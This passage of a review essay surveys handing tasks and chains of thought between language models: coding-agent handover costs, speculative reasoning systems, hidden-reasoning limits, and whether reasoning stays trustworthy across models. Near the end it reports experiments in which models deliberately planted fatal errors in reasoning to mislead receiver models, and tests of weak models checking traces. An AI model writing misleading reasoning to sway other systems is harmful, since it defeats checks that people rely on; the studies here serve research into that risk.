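The effect of timing fits the idea of anchoring fairly well. When the stronger model took over later, it received more of the weaker model's trajectory, and recovery after full transfer fell from 57% to 39% with Claude and from 44% to 30% with GPT. Recovery with files only also fell, but by less. When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, a later switch raised Haiku's recovery from 35% to 61%. Ganz and colleagues write that later switches improved recovery for weaker receivers in both families, but with full transfer Luna's fell slightly, from 81% to 77%.

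They also tested whether Opus would do better if told that a different model had produced the earlier work. They kept Haiku's full trajectory and added a message saying so. The pass rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, still below the 72.1% Opus reached on the same tasks when given only the files. The trajectory remained where Opus's own messages would normally be. Since Tsui found that models have a blind spot for errors in their own replies, moving the trajectory into the user's message would also be worth trying.

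The pattern does not hold for every kind of task. In one test with the Claude pair, the user revealed the requirements a few at a time. With full transfer, switching to the stronger model recovered 86% of the gap, while switching to the weaker one recovered only 31%. The receiver was the first model to have all the requirements, so its ability mattered more. With the GPT pair on difficult web searches, switching to the stronger model recovered 95.8% of the gap. A better model can reinterpret the search results already collected, which may make a weak model's trajectory less harmful there.

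Mathematics can also go the other way, since Llama-8B did worse when it inherited the opening of a stronger model's solution.

### Restarting was cheaper and better

Full transfer from Haiku to Opus was worse than throwing Haiku's work away. Continuing with the full trajectory cost $1.61 per task and solved 69.2% of the tasks. Stopping Haiku at the switch point and running Opus from scratch would have cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted steps, and solved 79.2%. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would have cost only $1.12.

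Ganz and colleagues calculated the cost of restarting by adding the cost of Haiku's steps to that of an existing Opus run, rather than running the restarts separately. This is reasonable because a restarted Opus receives none of Haiku's work.

Continuing costs so much because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. Opus costs more per token than Haiku, and it had to read 47 steps of Haiku's history, more steps than Opus usually takes to finish a task. Model developers charge less for text that a model has recently processed and cached, but the new model has no cache of the conversation. In Anthropic's coding tool, the first request after a switch has to read the entire conversation without a cache.

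The choice is less obvious with the GPT pair. Restarting Sol would have cost $0.51 and solved 83.7%, while full transfer cost $0.36 and solved 67.5%. Transferring only the files cost $0.50, so a restart would have solved another 4% of the tasks for one more cent.

For Claude, it is unclear whether files only is cheaper than a restart. It cost $0.81 in the main results but $0.94 in the comparison with the added message, even though the tasks were almost the same and the other costs hardly changed. On the hardest tasks, summaries and files only both became cheaper than running Opus alone, but Ganz and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because there were only about 24 tasks at each switch point.

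### Interrupted tasks and summaries

The solo runs serve as same-model controls for full transfer, because a model that continues its own complete trajectory has not been interrupted. Ganz and colleagues have no such control for the files-only condition. Opus might also do worse if it lost its own trajectory and kept only its edits.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran this kind of control with smaller open models. Qwen3.6-27B started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if there was one. This gave 181 interrupted tasks. Qwen itself or one of two other models then took over with the files alone, the full trajectory, a free-form summary or structured notes. The notes had fixed fields for things like changed files, test results and remaining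 doubts. These are the percentages solved:

| Receiver | Files only | Full trajectory | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (same model) | 46.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 34.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

Qwen gained 6.1 points from having its own trajectory back, and Gemma gained 6.6 points from having Qwen's. The confidence intervals are wide (roughly 1 to 12 points for both), but Gemma showed no sign of trouble using another model's trajectory. The trajectory seems to have helped mainly because it contained useful information. Devstral, which did worst with the files alone, gained the most.

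These gains fit the results for switches from a stronger model to a weaker one, since neither of the other receivers did better than Qwen with files only. They do not contradict the harm that weaker models' trajectories did to Opus and Sol. The studies also presented the trajectory differently. KC and Budathoki labeled it as historical evidence and told the receiver to check it, while Ganz and colleagues passed it on unannounced.

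The effect on effort was larger. Receivers given the full trajectory needed 57% to 59% fewer actions and tool results, at the median, than those given only the files. Summaries and notes reduced this work by 20% to 46%. The full trajectory made the first prompt about nine times as long as the summaries or notes did, but total prompt tokens still fell by at least half compared with files only, because the receivers had less to rediscover.

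The solved rates overstate how well the takeovers worked. In 61 of the 181 cases, the coding equivalent of answer leakage occurred: the files already contained a working solution, so the receiver only had to avoid breaking it. Of the 110 unfinished tasks that KC and Budathoki analyzed separately, receivers completed 14% to 24% with the files alone and 24% to 28% with the best form of context. Some of the late handovers from Sol to Luna may also have started from code that already worked, but Ganz and colleagues do not report how many.

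Summaries take fewer tokens to pass on than full trajectories, but they can leave out something the receiver needs, and the risk is greater if a task is handed over several times. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this in 56 small text-based worlds whose rules an agent had to discover. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next, which was another copy of the same model.

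When the next agent got the complete record of earlier games instead of a note, it did as well as a single agent with a full memory. Most of the loss from using notes came from writing each note from the previous one. Letting each writer see the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest, without making the notes longer. Coding tasks are quite different, but it also makes sense there to save the full trajectory and write each new summary from it.

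In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that the coding tool Cursor tells a model when it is taking over from another and warns it not to call tools that only the earlier model had. To save money, they tried summarizing the conversation at the switch, but found that summaries of complex tasks could lose important details. They generally recommend staying with one model for a whole conversation.

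### Beyond one family and one benchmark

*The Handoff Tax* tested two pairs of models, each pair from a single family, so its results may not apply to a switch from Claude to GPT, where the hidden reasoning would be lost and the models might prefer different tools. All four models used the same single tool.

The benchmark is also out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that it is increasingly contaminated: models may have seen the problems in training. This could bias the comparison as well as raise the scores, because a strong model that has partly memorized the official solution has more to gain from a fresh start than it would on unfamiliar code.

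OpenAI now recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, and Anthropic has since replaced Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 with version 5.5 of each. If the gap between a cheap and an expensive model shrinks, handing over between them will bring smaller gains or losses. The finding that a restart is cheaper also depends heavily on the price of having each model read old text.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested switching between models from different developers, but in short conversations. One model wrote every reply except the last, which another model wrote. They tried every combination of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, each of three requests adds new constraints, such as a word limit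 or a required keyword.

The baseline for each result was the receiver's score when it had written the whole conversation itself. On Multi-IF, the effect of switching ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CoQA, which was scored by word overlap with the correct answer, switching raised or lowered scores by up to about 4 points. Of the 72 switches on each benchmark, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF had statistically significant effects, while chance alone would produce about four on each.

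GPT-5 nano, a small model, gained at least 6 points on Multi-IF when it continued from any other model's opening, which again fits the idea that inherited text moves a receiver's performance towards the provider's. However, Khraishi and colleagues note that the effect partly reflects how well the provider had met the earlier constraints, so the gain may overstate how much the receiver itself improved.

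Adding one number for the provider and one for the receiver predicted 70% of the variation in these effects on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. That would leave a fairly small role for compatibility between particular models, but the receiver's number may partly be noise. Every switch to a given receiver is compared with the same baseline, the receiver's score on its own. If that score happened to be low, the receiver would appear to gain from almost every provider.

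Switches among the three GPT-5 models had almost no effect on CoQA scores. Khraishi and colleagues attribute this to shared conventions, but in their table the CoQA scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 hardly changed whichever company's model came first, which suggests a different explanation. On Multi-IF, switches within the GPT-5 family changed scores by up to 10.6 points.

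## Systems that divide one chain of reasoning among models

*SplitReason* (Akhauri, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in hardware tests, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 15 tokens a second and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 150. Much of a long chain of thought is routine, such as restating the problem or substituting a number. If the small model wrote those parts and the large model wrote only the difficult ones, the pair might be nearly as accurate as the large model while taking much less time and money.

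In the examples so far, each chain passed from one model to another once, at a point the experimenter or user chose. Some of the systems below switch models many times within one chain, so they need a rule for when to switch.

### The large model writes the opening

The simplest design has a single handover. A large model writes a limited number of reasoning steps, software stops it, and a small model continues to the answer. Neither model needs training. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this design reasoning reuse. In *Towards Reasoning Reuse*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, they varied the number of steps and how the prompt presented them, and measured accuracy and token use. They present the result as a demonstration that small models can reuse the steps, not as a finished system.

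Results from two other systems suggest how much it helps to have the large model write the opening steps, though in both it also helped later. In *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the large model wrote the first 40 steps on a sample of AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 37.3%, and the average time rose from 270 to 293 seconds. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, with accuracy falling by 25.4 percentage points without the large model's first 20 steps. That is hard to believe, because the system scored only 29.6% with those steps and so would have scored about 4% without them. The figure may be a relative fall of 25.4%, which would leave 22%.

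Switching models after a fixed number of steps is also a crude rule. *SPECS* (2025) recommends letting the large model write until a reward model gives the partial solution a high score, then switching to the small one.

### The small model drafts and the large model scores

SpecReason reverses the roles:

1. The small model writes one step, roughly a sentence or a short calculation.
2. The large model reads the step and gives it a score from 0 to 9.
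3. If the score reaches a threshold, usually 7, the step stays.
4. Otherwise the software deletes the step and the large model writes a new one.
5. The small model drafts the next step from the combined text.

In one AIME problem, a woman walks 9 kilometers at *s* kilometers per hour, which takes four hours including *t* minutes in a coffee shop. The small model wrote 240 − *t* = 9/*s*, which equates minutes with hours. The large model gave this step a score of 2 and replaced it with 9/*s* + *t*/60 = 4, and the small model continued from there. When the small model worked alone, it answered 1,055 minutes instead of the correct 204.

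Pan and colleagues paired two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-Preview, with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, without training any of them to cooperate. On AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the pairs ran 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone. The small model wrote 37% to 80% of the steps.

Accuracy also rose by 0.4 to 9.0 points, in large part because the small models write shorter traces, so the pair finished more often within the limit of 8,192 tokens per run. One pair's advantage over the large model on AIME fell from 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 4.7 points with 8,192.

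With enough room to finish, the advantage can turn into a large loss. Liu and He (2026), in *ConfSpec*, reran SpecReason with limits of at least 32,000 tokens. They used two pairs, one from DeepSeek's R1-distilled models (1.5B and 32B) and one from Qwen3 (1.7B and 32B). These are averages over AIME, AMC (an easier competition), MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and a set of short programming tasks:

| System | R1 pair: accuracy | Speed | Qwen3 pair: accuracy | Speed |
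|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 82.0% | 1.00× | 86.3% | 1.00× |
| SpecReason, threshold 7 | 64.8% | 1.72× | 68.0% | 1.36× |
| SpecReason, threshold 9 | 76.5% | 0.96× | 80.5% | 1.09× |
| ConfSpec | 81.5% | 1.68× | 86.2% | 1.30× |

On AIME, the R1 pair with threshold 7 scored 38.3%, compared with 68.5% for the large model. Some of this loss may come from a badly chosen threshold, since Pan and colleagues had already needed stricter thresholds for some large models. But even at the strictest setting, both pairs lost almost 6 points and saved little or no time.

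The score is probably the weak point. When Zhao and colleagues had four large models score the same trace, the averages ranged from 1.87 to 8.93, so a threshold of 7 would pass nearly everything with one model and almost nothing with another. QwQ-32B rejected 56.8% of the small model's steps on AIME, but it also rejected 53.4% of its own. Pan and colleagues defend the scores by showing that they correlate with those of the Math-Shepherd reward model, but this is weak support because the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's labels missed most faulty steps.

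### Comparing two versions of a step

ConfSpec compares steps instead of scoring them. The small model drafts five steps, and the large model writes its own version of all five at the same time. The small model then judges whether the two versions of each step mean the same thing. If it gives its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the large model decides. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining drafts.

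As the table shows, this nearly preserved the large model's accuracy, again without training. However, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 cut the R1 pair's average accuracy from 81.5% to 72.6%. The small model's confident verdicts also agreed with the large model's only 81% of the time for the R1 pair and 87% for Qwen3.

ConfSpec saves time but not large-model tokens. The large model still writes a version of every drafted step, including the ones the software later discards. The system is faster because the large model can write five steps in parallel. Someone who pays per token would probably spend more than with the large model alone.

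### Calling the large model on a trigger

TrigReason avoids checking every step. The large model writes the first 20 steps and the small model takes over. After that, two events bring the large model back:

- **Overconfidence:** the small model was nearly certain (above about 95%) of more than 85% of the tokens in a step. The large model rewrites that step.
- **Hesitation:** three steps in a row contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". The large model writes one step.

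TrigReason treats the small model's confidence as a warning, whereas ConfSpec treats it as a reason for trust. Both could be right, because the small model writes a new step in TrigReason but compares two finished steps in ConfSpec, and it could easily be better calibrated at one task than the other.

The evidence for the overconfidence trigger is thin. Zhao and colleagues found at least one overconfident step in 94.6% of the traces with clear errors, and contrast this with the 38.1% of all steps that were overconfident. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is a percentage of traces and the second is a percentage of steps. If 38.1% of steps are overconfident, a trace of only ten steps would contain at least one about 99% of the time, with or without an error. Turning the trigger off did lower accuracy, but having a stronger model rewrite a quarter of the steps should help however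 they are chosen. The study didn't compare the trigger with rewriting the same number of steps at random.

The evidence for the hesitation trigger is stronger. It activated on under 5% of steps, and accuracy on AIME was 29.6% with it, compared with 23.3% without it.

The tests paired QwQ-32B or a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a small model of 0.6 or 1.5 billion parameters, again without training. With an 8,192-token limit, the pairs averaged 105.8% of the large model's accuracy on AIME 2024, 104.7% on AIME 2025 and 99.6% on GPQA Diamond. With longer limits, the pairs fell behind the large model, as SpecReason did.

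In a more realistic test, the small model ran locally and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, ran in the cloud. TrigReason reduced the cloud bill by 73.3% and the time by 43.9% compared with SpecReason, which itself cost 42% more and took 22% longer than DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. TrigReason therefore cost about 38% as much as the large model alone and took about 69% as long. It scored 2.5 points lower.

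### Training the small model to hand over

SplitReason is the only one of these systems that trains a model to work with another. A DeepSeek model marked the hardest parts of about 18,000 mathematics traces. Akhauri and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write an opening tag before each hard part and a closing tag after it. When the opening tag appears, the large model takes over. The small model reads the large model's output as it is generated and takes control back by producing the closing tag.

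Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, properly paired tags and a moderate share of marked text. The large model took no part in this training, so training takes little compute and the user can choose any large model, but the small model received no feedback on whether a handover helped.

These are the results on AIME 2024, where the small model alone scored 17.3%. The large model wrote about 5% of the tokens:

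| Large model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the pair | Time alone | Time of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.3% | 44.0% | 1,934 s | 1,190 s |
| 14B | 52.0% | 45.3% | 2,090 s | 1,640 s |
| 32B | 64.0% | 45.6% | 3,143 s | 1,805 s |

A little help from a large model improves the small model's results a lot, but the pair still scores 18 points below the 32B model. The choice of large model makes little difference, so the small model, which writes about 95% of the text, probably limits the pair's performance.

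The 8B result is strange because the pair did far better than either model alone. Handing over 5% to 10% of the text at random points also worked well, raising accuracy by up to 20 points. Perhaps any change of model gets the small model out of a loop. Handing the same passages to another copy of the small model would be a useful control.

Akhauri and colleagues claim speedups of four to six times, but the measured times with the 32B model show a speedup of 1.7 times. In a simulation where the two models read and write at the same time, the pair takes 918 seconds, a speedup of 3.4 times.

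### What a handover costs

A receiver has to read the prefix before it can continue, but this takes little time on a developer's own hardware. *Speculative Thinking* (2025) found that reading many tokens takes about as long as writing one, if there is enough memory. At the reading speed of 2,500 tokens per second that Akhauri and colleagues measured, a 32B model reads an 8,000-token prefix in about 3 seconds. It could write 48 tokens in the same time.

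Customers of a commercial service pay by the token, and there the cost of reading matters more. Suppose the large model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the small one costs $0.20 and $1. These are invented prices. Each trace has 10,000 tokens, and we can ignore the question because it is short. For 1,000 problems:

| Arrangement | Large model reads | Large model writes | Small model reads | Small model writes | Total |
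|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | – | $100 | – | – | $100.00 |
| Small model alone | – | – | – | $10 | $10.00 |
| Large writes the first 20%, small the rest | – | $20 | $0.40 | $8 | $28.40 |
| Small writes the first 80%, large the rest | $16 | $20 | – | $8 | $44.00 |

In both of the last two rows, the large model writes 2,000 tokens per problem. The second costs 50% more because the large model also has to read 8,000 tokens of the cheaper model's work. Handovers from Haiku to Opus in coding tasks were likewise expensive because Opus had to read Haiku's long histories.

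The totals assume that the handover doesn't change the length of the trace. If the small model loses track of the reasoning and writes 30,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the total in the third row rises to $50.40.

Frequent switching is much more expensive. Suppose the 10,000 tokens come in 200 steps and the large model scores each one. Pan and colleagues kept the earlier text in memory on their own hardware, so the large model read only about 70 new tokens per check. Through a commercial service, each check is a new request containing the whole chain so far, which averages about 5,000 tokens, so 200 checks come to about 1 million tokens per problem. Even with a 90% discount on recently processed text, the checks alone would cost about $200 for the 1,000 problems, twice the price of using the large model for everything. This probably helps explain why SpecReason raised the bill in the cloud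 test.

### Stopping when the receivers agree

Stopping the large model early can also save money. Cheng and colleagues propose a rule for this that does not require knowing the correct answer. After each tenth of the provider's trace, several receivers answer from the prefix. If they all give the same answer twice in a row, the provider stops and that answer is final. If this never happens, the receivers answer from the complete trace.

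They simulated the rule on the finished traces from their main experiment. With four receivers, the results were:

| Problems | Test | Change in accuracy from the provider's own (points) | Share of the provider's tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Forced answer | +1.51 | 81.6% |
| AIME | Free continuation | −0.74 | 73.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | Forced answer | −2.76 | 67.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Free continuation | −0.73 | 55.9% |
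| ZebraLogic | Forced answer | −0.56 | 93.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Free continuation | +0.28 | 89.2% |

The second cut is important. Stopping the provider the first time the four receivers agree uses 67.8% of the tokens, but the accuracy of forced answers on AIME is then 11.93 points below the provider's.

The receivers can agree on a wrong answer because they all read the same prefix, which can mislead them in the same way. If four receivers each chose a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, independently, all four would choose it together only about once in 600 problems. But in the algebra problem from the first section, four receivers forced to answer too early might all copy the intermediate result, 24. If the provider then used a tenth of its trace to check that number, the receivers might all copy it again, and the rule would stop the provider just before it reached the right answer.

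On AIME, 91.7% of the forced agreements that lasted two cuts came after the trace had stated the correct answer, compared with 66.9% of first agreements. So with forced answers, the rule mostly removes the checking a provider does after solving the problem. On multiple-choice questions, receivers can also agree because they learned the same mistake in training.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the token shares leave out the receivers' own work. At the invented prices above, free continuation on AIME would save the provider $26 of its $100. But four receivers making five attempts each at about seven cuts would produce about 140 continuations per problem. At 2,000 tokens each, these would cost $280. Forced answers are only a few tokens long, so the receivers would cost less than $10, mostly for reading, and the provider would save $18. Forced answers are therefore more practical, at least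 for mathematics.

### When the reasoning is hidden

SpecReason, ConfSpec and SplitReason used open models, and the cloud test of TrigReason used a DeepSeek service. These designs are harder to build with closed models, because a second model can continue a chain of thought only if it is given the text.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return only a summary in readable form. A different model writes this summary, which is off by default on most current Claude models. Anthropic charges for all the hidden tokens. A developer who wanted Claude to start a chain of thought would therefore pay for the full reasoning but could pass only the summary to another company's small model.

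Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the reply may not work either, because some Claude models can refuse. Another model's reasoning also can't be passed to Claude through one of its empty thinking blocks, because the software ignores any text added there.

Anthropic has also tightened the rules for sending encrypted reasoning back. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service returns an error if the developer has changed anything in the conversation before a thinking block, unless the developer agrees to drop that block. The same rule applies to four other models for accounts created since August 31, 2026. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, which reasoning reuse requires. Anthropic says the purpose is to stop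 unauthorized distillation.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also encourages developers to send earlier reasoning back to the model. The open gpt-oss models produce a readable chain of thought, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models do not provide one through its Chat Completions interface.

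These limits affect some designs more than others. A closed model can still score an open model's steps, because it only has to read them. It can also write a replacement step as an ordinary reply. But it may generate reasoning before each reply, and the customer pays for that reasoning even when the visible reply is a single-digit score.

A developer can also ask a closed model for a plan or partial solution and give that to a small model. This text may even be more useful than the opening of a raw trace. But if the closed model has already solved the whole problem in its hidden reasoning, having a cheaper model finish the visible part saves almost nothing.

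## What interchangeable reasoning would show about trust

People who rely on a language model for important decisions need to know how far to trust its written reasoning. Lu and colleagues propose handovers as a test, "probing whether reasoning remains both coherent and reliable under model substitution". They expect interchangeable reasoning to matter for alignment, verification and interpretability as well as efficiency.

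The paper doesn't spell out the argument, but it would go roughly like this. The model that continues the chain has different weights from the model that started it and no access to that model's activations. If it can still reach the right answer from a half-finished chain, the chain must make sense outside the model that wrote it. Others, including people, can then check the reasoning too. A system whose models can continue one another's reasoning should therefore be more trustworthy than one in which only the model that wrote the reasoning can use it.

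The first step is sound, at least for the parts of the text that the receiver actually used. A private code, like the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number, would have stopped it. But the conclusion depends on four separate claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The text is useful | Run the receiver with and without the prefix |
| The reasoning is correct | Check each step against the problem |
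| The text reflects how the provider reached its answer (faithfulness) | Change what influences the provider and see whether its text reveals the change |
| The combined system is dependable | Run it many times, including on bad prefixes |

A handover experiment tests the first claim. To see why the others don't follow, suppose a jacket costs $84 after a 30% discount and the task is to find the original price, which is 84 / 0.7 = $120.

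A provider might write "84 plus 30 is 114, and 6 for tax makes 120." The receiver can copy 120, so the text is useful even though the reasoning is nonsense. Another provider might write "To undo a 30% discount, add 30% back." If the receiver makes the same mistake, both models arrive at $109.20 and the handover appears to work. A receiver that would have reached $120 on its own might also accept the false step because it sounds reasonable. A third provider might have memorized the answer from its training data and then write out correct algebra. The receiver could continue the algebra easily, but the text would not show where the provider's answer came from.

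A failed handover does not prove that the text is unfaithful, either. The Catalan program's trace is faithful, since the program calculates with the numbers it writes, yet a second program can't use it. More often, the receiver may be too weak for the next step. The models in Li and Goyal's study usually failed the hardest problems even when given most of a correct trace, which is evidence about those models, not about whether the trace was faithful.

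### Agreeing and being right

Pal and colleagues measured what happens when several models read the same reasoning. They used five reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 100 problems. In MedCalc-Bench, the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. In Instruction Induction, it is given five input-output pairs and describes the rule that connects them.

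Pal and colleagues had one model write a complete chain of thought, then used a separate model, o4-mini, to remove any explicit statement of the answer. They placed the remaining text in each model's thinking block and had the model answer. They measured accuracy and consistency, which is how often two models give the same answer after reading the same text.

Consistency rose from 25% to as much as 66% on MedCalc-Bench, and from 54% to 62% on Instruction Induction. Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench changed much less (in percent):

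| Reasoning in the thinking block | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The model's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| Nemotron's | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| OpenThinker's | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS's | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| QwQ's | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
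| DAPO's | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

With OpenThinker's reasoning, all five models scored between 21% and 26%. GPT-OSS fell 17 points from the 43% it scored with its own reasoning. Sharing the same reasoning made the models more alike. Weak models improved when the reasoning was good, but bad reasoning lowered the scores of strong ones.

Some of the agreement must have been on wrong answers. Two models can't both be right more often than the weaker one is, so the share of cases in which both are right can't exceed their average accuracy. The highest average accuracy that Pal and colleagues report for these five models on MedCalc-Bench is 40%, across all the kinds of reasoning they compared, including the jointly written chains described below. If the 66% consistency comes from the same runs, at least 26 of those 66 percentage points were shared mistakes. Pal and colleagues also report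 that models converged on the same wrong answer when the text didn't state that answer.

Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if the models reach their answers separately. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 70% of the time, independently, and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. They are both right 49% of the time and make the same mistake 3% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 94% of cases. But if the second model always follows the first one's reasoning, they agree every time and are right only 70% of the time.

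A training experiment in the same paper shows even more clearly that agreement can rise without accuracy. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models on MedCalc-Bench, and had the five models from the larger study read their reasoning before and after training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the readers' consistency rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy went from 30% to 29%. For Llama-3.2-3B, consistency rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%. A developer who saw only the consistency scores would think both models had become better providers.

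### Building a chain that other models expect

Pal and colleagues also tried to produce reasoning that depends less on any one model. Two models suggest possible next sentences of up to 15 tokens each. The software adds the one that a third model rates least surprising to the chain. The process repeats from the longer text, so the model writing the chain can change at every sentence.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. If a sentence has *n* tokens with log-probabilities ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, then

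perplexity = exp(−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / *n*)

A sentence has a perplexity of 2 if the third model gave each token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave each token a probability of one tenth. Choosing the lowest perplexity favors sentences the third model rates as likely, whether or not they are true. A common mistake like "add 30% back" could easily be chosen over a correct but unusual step.

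The method made models agree more, but it hardly made them more accurate. The three combinations in the accuracy results averaged 38% to 40% on MedCalc-Bench, while GPT-OSS's reasoning alone gave 39%.

The paper also links consistency with human ratings. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare each read explanations from GPT-OSS, DAPO and two of the combinations for five MedCalc-Bench problems. Participants rated how clear the steps were, how easy they were to follow and how confident they felt that they had understood, and then ranked the explanations. The sources that produced more agreement among models also got better ratings. Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency predicts human preference better than accuracy does.

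This comparison covers only four sources. They led to nearly the same average accuracy on the full problem set (38% to 40%), so accuracy could hardly have predicted anything. The participants rated how understandable the explanations were, since many lacked the medical knowledge to use them. If the link is real, it is as much a warning as a recommendation, because a wrong explanation that persuades other models may persuade people too.

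### Following a corrupted chain

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether bad reasoning could make a model give up a correct answer. Their paper first appeared under a title about "reusability and verifiability", but the current version drops reusability. It defines verifiability as

100 × (questions on which the receiver gives the provider's answer) / (all questions)

This measures agreement, since the receiver scores a point for matching a wrong answer as well as a right one. The receiver also doesn't have to verify anything. Its prompt is to answer using the logic provided, and the provider's instructions are to end the reasoning with a final answer. If that answer stayed in, a receiver could get a perfect score by copying it.

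For the second measure, deceptiveness, each provider rewrote its own correct reasoning to include one fatal error, keeping the length and tone but leaving out the final answer. Deceptiveness is the percentage of questions a receiver had answered correctly alone that it got wrong after reading the corrupted version. These are the averages over 28 pairs of models:

| Questions | Verifiability | Deceptiveness |
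|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.6% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 96.0% | 40.4% |
| ARC (school science) | 81.9% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 29.9% |

Corrupted reasoning did the most damage on the arithmetic questions, where the receivers also followed intact reasoning most closely. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that high verifiability therefore doesn't protect the receivers, since reasoning that reliably leads them to a right conclusion can lead them to a wrong one just as well. They found similar results on new questions written for the study, so memory of the original questions probably doesn't explain the pattern.

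The size of the harm is less certain. On its own, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 304 of 833 arithmetic questions correctly, far fewer than it should if it could write out its steps. The receivers apparently had little room to reason, which would also have made it hard to check the corrupted chain. The measure also doesn't correct for lucky answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway. The two human annotators and the model that judged the chains agreed on 925 of 1,000 sampled corrupted chains and considered about a quarter of those incoherent, so some receivers may have been confused rather than persuaded.

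Harm depended more on which model provided the reasoning than on which model received it. Corrupted chains from Phi-4-reasoning did the most damage on all four question sets, and those from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did the least. But the DeepSeek model often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct version, so its score partly reflects refusals, which would not protect a receiving model from the DeepSeek model's unintentional mistakes.

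Larger receiving models were not reliably better at resisting corrupted reasoning. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best on all four question sets, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B, which is five times its size.

### Can a weak model check the reasoning?

Continuing a chain and checking it are different tasks. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether providers whose partial traces help weak models (measured by first-order transfer utility) also write traces that weak models can check. They gave a small model the problem and a complete trace and asked it whether the trace was correct.

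Some of the wrong traces were genuine failures on problems that most of the providers got wrong. In the rest, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end with as few changes as possible. Roytburg and colleagues measured precision, the share of rejected traces that were really wrong, and recall, the share of wrong traces that the small model rejected.

These are the rank correlations between transfer utility and precision when Phi-3-Mini did the checking:

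| Problems | Wrong traces | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted errors | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MATH | Genuine failures | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Inserted errors | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | Inserted errors | 0.77 | −0.09 |

On MATH, recall also rose with transfer utility. On the LSAT it did not (−0.32, which could be chance), so a helpful provider's traces led to fewer false alarms but did not help catch more errors. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, no positive relationship remained after controlling for length.

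The difference probably comes from the information needed to check a step. A small model can check a line of algebra using only the line before it, and a step in a logic puzzle using the stated rules. But if a chemistry trace contains the wrong property for a compound, clear writing won't help a model that hasn't learned the right one. Easy-to-follow reasoning therefore seems to help with checking procedures much more than with checking facts.

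Even on MATH, the evidence is weaker for genuine mistakes. A correlation of 0.48 across about a dozen providers could be due to chance. Precision also depends on the share of traces that are wrong. Suppose a checker rejects 80% of wrong traces and 10% of correct ones. Its precision is 89% if half the traces are wrong, but only 47% if a tenth are. Unless the test pools had the same share of wrong traces for every provider, an accurate provider could seem hard to check just because it made few mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues also caution that a correlation doesn't show that raising transfer utility would make traces easier to check.

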